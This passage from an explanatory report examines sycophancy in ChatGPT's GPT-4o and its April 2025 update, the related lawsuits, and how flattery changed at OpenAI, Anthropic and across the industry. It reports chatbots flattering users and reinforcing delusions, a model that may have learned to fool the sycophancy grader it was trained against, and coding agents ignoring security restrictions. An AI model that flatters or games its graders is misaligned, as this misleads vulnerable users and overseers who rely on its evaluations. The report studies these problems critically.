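The states allege a trade-off, but until a court tests that allegation, it is little more than an opinion. The eight states' suits add less weight than eight independent suits would, because the states share the same lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later private suit that also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement above safety.

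A verdict against OpenAI might not show whether it was an accident or a chosen trade-off. The claims in the Soelberg case include strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. A verdict on that claim could therefore be consistent with an accident, negligence or a trade-off. The states' charge of deception is more likely to require a close look at what the company knew when it described ChatGPT as safe.

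### Months of GPT-4o, days of HH

The April update, HH, could not have caused most of the alleged harm. It was the default for about four days. Versions of GPT-4o were available in ChatGPT from May 2024 and remained the default until August 2025, so those four days were roughly 1% of that period.

The individual cases also don't fit the single weekend when HH was live. Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH launched. Soelberg died on 5 August, more than three months after it was withdrawn, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* describes hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o over several months. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide. In another of the seven suits,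 an amended complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) identifies GPT-4o itself as the defective product and accuses Altman over decisions made in 2024. Attributing these deaths to HH's launch overlooks more than a year of product decisions.

The April update still matters to these cases because OpenAI learned from it how recklessly ChatGPT could validate people. Before the launch, the company could say it had not expected this, but from 27 April it no longer could. If GG or a later version then harmed someone in a similar way, it would be very hard to call the harm an accident, and the dispute would be over whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or had knowingly accepted the danger. The company could reply that it was working on better tests and that HH had been much worse than the versions around it. The case for a trade-off is therefore potentially stronger for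 the months after the rollback than for the launch that caused the scandal.

### What discovery could settle

The plaintiffs could obtain evidence that outsiders lack through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In their petition, they expect "terabytes" of electronic records and many depositions, which are interviews under oath. Judge Murphy barred motions about discovery until a new judge took charge of the coordinated cases.

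The record of the launch decision would be the most useful document. If it shows that the approvers were told of the testers' objection only as a matter of tone, they were probably negligent at worst. If it shows that they were warned about flattery or vulnerable users and went ahead because of the gain in return visits, it would come close to proving a trade-off. The product team's goals for spring 2025 would show whether anyone's targets or bonuses depended on daily use. The findings of the staff whom Altman had asked to look into the strange emails in March would show whether OpenAI had connected validation with danger before HH.

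OpenAI's other launches may be just as informative. If the company had previously held back a version because testers disliked its manner, even though users returned to it more often, the approvers probably did not routinely put growth first. If the company had always released such versions despite testers' objections, that would strongly support the trade-off reading, even without a memo in which the company admitted the trade-off.

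Some of this may never become public. Lawyers pick the documents that help their side, and busy managers seldom write down a risk they have decided to ignore. Witnesses will also describe what they expected in April 2025 knowing what followed. And the cases could settle, as the state attorneys general's dispute with Meta did in August 2026, before any court has to decide what the people who approved HH knew.

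## Whether flattery declined under new procedures and at other laboratories

Evidence from after the rollback helps test the explanations for HH without relying on OpenAI's internal records. If faulty procedures were the whole cause, flattery should have nearly disappeared once OpenAI fixed them, and companies that had tested for sycophancy earlier should show little of it. If training on human approval encourages flattery regardless of procedures, some should remain at every company, even those with good tests, and it should increase again when a company tries to make its model more likeable. Both causes could also contribute, with training encouraging flattery and procedures determining how much of it reaches users. Better procedures would then reduce flattery a lot without ending it.

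### The version that came back

HH's predecessor, GG, counts against the purely procedural explanation. GG had been public for about four weeks when HH replaced it, and Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered both. OpenAI's ordinary training and review had therefore produced a model that its chief executive found too sycophantic even before the changes that went wrong in April.

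It would help to know whether OpenAI had trained GG on the user-feedback signal. OpenAI wrote that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", which most naturally means that GG was trained without it. But "additional" could mean that OpenAI already used one such signal and added another. OpenAI's usual reward criteria already included whether users liked the responses, so GG probably learned from user approval in some form, though perhaps not from a reward computed directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

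If GG lacked the new signal, the signal worsened an existing tendency to flatter but did not create it. Nobody can tell from public evidence how much of HH's flattery came from GG, because OpenAI has not published comparable sycophancy scores for the two.

Besides rolling back the update, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in production, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-4o's successor. The report acknowledges that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. OpenAI therefore began with a fairly weak repair to a model it already considered too flattering.

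### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made its promises in two statements. On 29 April, it said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The 2 May statement was mostly about how the company approves launches. Some of these promises are much easier to trace than others.

| Promise | What can be traced from outside |
|---|---|
| Train models away from sycophancy | OpenAI used a reward against sycophancy in training GPT-5 |
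| Test for sycophancy before a launch | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5, and said it had tested a later, warmer version |
| Let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch | OpenAI described blocking tests for GPT-6 Astra, but for misbehaviour by coding agents |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test with interested users | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", so a launch without one breaks no promise |
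| Give hands-on testing more weight | Very little, because a launch that testers stop may leave no public trace |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | OpenAI announced the warmer GPT-5, but the notice mentioned no limitations |

The warmer version of GPT-5, from August 2025, is the closest parallel to the April update, because OpenAI was again adjusting the default personality to please users. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's notice, which said that users had found GPT-5 too formal, that they would now see "small, genuine touches like 'Good question'", and that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy". This was an improvement on April, when OpenAI had neither announced the change of personality in any detail nor tested for sycophancy. But the notice gave no scores, and the user who started the thread complained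 that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before. Complimenting users regardless of what they ask is mildly sycophantic, so whether the update passed depends a lot on what OpenAI's test counted as sycophancy.

In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also introduced a set of test conversations for emotional reliance. It said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

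OpenAI also began to look for distress among its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that after GPT-5's release, a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations. The team saw possible signs of mania or psychosis in about 0.07% of users (some 560,000 people) and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. The company lacked this kind of feedback when it approved HH, the April update, though the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

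The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check. The best evidence would be a model that OpenAI held back because of its manner even though users liked it. Among OpenAI's recent publications, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest. It describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, but these concern problems such as an agent ignoring a security restriction, which is very different from a chatbot praising a bad business plan.

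A lower test score does not automatically stop OpenAI from releasing a chat model. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the Instant version did slightly worse on offline mental health tests than the October model, though better than the August one. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower on emotional reliance than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes that drop as not statistically significant and reports that online experiments found no increase in undesirable responses. Both releases may have been sensible, since small declines are often noise. But OpenAI still weighs a model's results against one another, as it did with HH, although it now has more of the relevant results.

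### How much less GPT-5 flattered

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training as well as the tests. Staff scored the sycophancy of responses to conversations resembling ChatGPT's real traffic and used the scores as a reward signal. They then compared the new models with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a bad reply.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o |
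|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | −72% |

OpenAI also ran early A/B tests that measured sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

A fall of that size supports the view that OpenAI could have prevented much of the flattery. Still, between a quarter and a third of the flattery that the A/B tests had found in GPT-4o remained. OpenAI reported only the relative change, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was before or after. If 4% of GPT-4o's replies had been sycophantic (an invented figure), a 69% fall would leave about 1.2%, or 12 million in every billion.

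The decline in flattery may also be smaller than these scores suggest, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores as its result. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used for both, the model may partly have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects. It might, for instance, stop calling a business plan "genius" but still fail to mention its flaw.

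An outside audit suggests that the improvement was real. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, which software developers use. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour and four kinds of good.

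In the ordinary interface, after allowing for severity, graders found three times as much bad behaviour per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. This included sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 showed only slightly more good behaviour, such as pushing back, and Kirgis and colleagues concluded that it "remains sycophantic and rarely pushes back against the user". The threefold difference is a rough estimate, because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface and agreement between the graders was moderate. But its direction matches OpenAI's results, and the auditors had no stake in the outcome.

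The trend is harder to follow into 2026. The GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra cards report tests in which simulated users pressure the model in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant, and Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. The metric is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so a model could score perfectly and still overpraise poems. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its tests and graders keep changing. For both reasons, these results cannot extend the series that began with 0.145.

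### Whether earlier testing protected Anthropic

Anthropic is the best test of the prediction about other companies, because it had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations. The companies were looking for bad tendencies in difficult situations, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter them. But they show that Anthropic still had the problem three years after it developed its evaluation.

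Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) later reported a much larger measurement from real use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for questions about spirituality. Relationship questions made up only 12% of the guidance conversations, but at a 25% rate they would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

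Claude often went wrong by agreeing that an absent partner was at fault after hearing only one side. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't.

These figures suggest that an early test is not enough, but they do not show that good tests are useless. Anthropic's 2022 evaluation measured agreement with stated opinions, so no one could have predicted from it how Claude would respond to a one-sided account of a marriage. When Anthropic did measure relationship advice, it found the weakness and wrote artificial conversations to train against it. A separate copy of Claude graded the responses by Anthropic's written principles, so this training did not reward answers based on users' approval.

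Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic cautioned that it could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things had changed between the models. The test conversations were also real ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and almost any new model would look better on examples chosen for its predecessors' mistakes. But Opus 4.7 had to continue each conversation as if it had given the flattering replies itself, which made the test harder.

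Reducing flattery can also make a model unpleasant. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had slightly increased. A company that tested only for sycophancy could easily make its model needlessly harsh without noticing.

### Flattery across the industry

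Sycophancy extends beyond these two companies. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the experiments on personal conflicts, also tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all were sycophantic to varying degrees, Fortune (2026) reported. The variation matters as much as the prevalence, because companies would not differ if approval alone determined how much their systems flattered users.

Stanford researchers followed known weaknesses of language models over several years, Gubailovsky reports in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

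One would expect that contrast if approval were part of the cause. Users dislike invented references once they notice them, so correcting that fault mostly pleases users, while correcting sycophancy can displease them. The finding is hard to reconcile with the large improvements OpenAI and Anthropic reported, but each company used its own tests and compared new models only with its own recent ones. Sycophancy could have fallen between particular versions while rising across the industry over several years.

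### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT, and many users immediately objected. Some found GPT-5 "stiff and robotic", according to Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI models, and others told OpenAI that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was several hundred thousand people, and users of the free version could not choose it.

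*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyses 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. It compares posts from before and after each model's release, and finds a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. It also summarises a study by Lai of about 1,500 posts on X from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Lai found that some people had built their work around the model, while others were attached to it as a companion.

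The protests show that pressure for a more agreeable model can come from outside the company. OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer and letting users choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". The recovery on Reddit came with GPT-5.1, whose Instant version did slightly worse on the mental health tests. This sequence fits the prediction that unwanted behaviour tends to return when a company tries to be liked. But it is only one case, and a small decline on mental health tests is not the same as more flattery.

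GPT-4o's supporters may have missed its warmth, its creative writing or a tool they knew well, rather than its flattery, and OpenAI had taken it away without notice. People who campaign for a chatbot are also likely to be its most devoted users. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models on Reddit rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so a new model might have had a hostile reception whatever its personality.

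In April, OpenAI's most vocal users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much, yet in August vocal users demanded it back. These may have been different people, and the version the August users wanted was not HH. A user can also dislike being called a genius for a silly idea and still enjoy a chatbot that takes their side in an argument. If so, public ridicule will tend to remove the crudest flattery and leave the more persuasive kind.

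Demand does not excuse the company. OpenAI decided what to reward in training and what to make the default, and it eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests. But demand does make a repair harder to keep in place, as Turley's "Code Orange" message showed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

GPT-5 was a new model with new training, including a direct penalty for sycophancy, so its improvement can't be credited to better launch procedures alone. It also doesn't show how much a missing test or an ignored tester contributed to the problem in April. ChatGPT's users had changed too. Their number grew from 500 million a week in the spring to 800 million by October, and press coverage of the April update may have led some of them to distrust praise.

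The measurements also differ in what they count. Anthropic counted conversations that included any sycophancy, OpenAI sampled single replies, and the independent auditors graded how severe the sycophancy was in each turn, so Claude's 9% is not a basis for ranking it above or below GPT-5.

The same model can give very different results depending on how and when it is tested. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT interface. That gap is not much smaller than the threefold one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most outside researchers use the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so their rankings may not describe the product that people use. When Kirgis and colleagues retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

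Despite these problems, the evidence fits poorly with a purely procedural explanation, since sycophancy remained in GPT-5 after OpenAI started testing for it, and in Claude years after Anthropic did. But if training for approval made flattery inevitable, the large declines would be just as hard to explain. The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations, in which companies can cut flattery substantially by measuring it in the right situations and training against it, but have to keep doing so.

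The remaining flattery may have causes other than human approval. Models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of politeness and praise, and Claude's errors about relationships came partly from having only one person's account. To separate these causes, a company would have to retrain a model without users' approval in the reward. OpenAI could also test HH, GG and GPT-5 on the same prompts with the same grader, which would at least make their results comparable.

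### Who can examine the next case

Outsiders could not have run either comparison in April 2025, and the auditors who tested the ChatGPT interface still had to copy messages into it by hand. They could see the models' responses, but not the reward signals, A/B results or testers' objections.

Some outsiders have had closer access. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have tested OpenAI models before release.

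An assessor with access to launch records could have compared HH's popularity in the A/B test with the testers' complaints and asked who had known about both. But outsiders do not get those records just by testing a model. As of May 2025, OpenAI used outside testers for frontier models and risky new features. Outside testers would therefore probably not have examined an update like HH, which the company expected to be too subtle to need an announcement.
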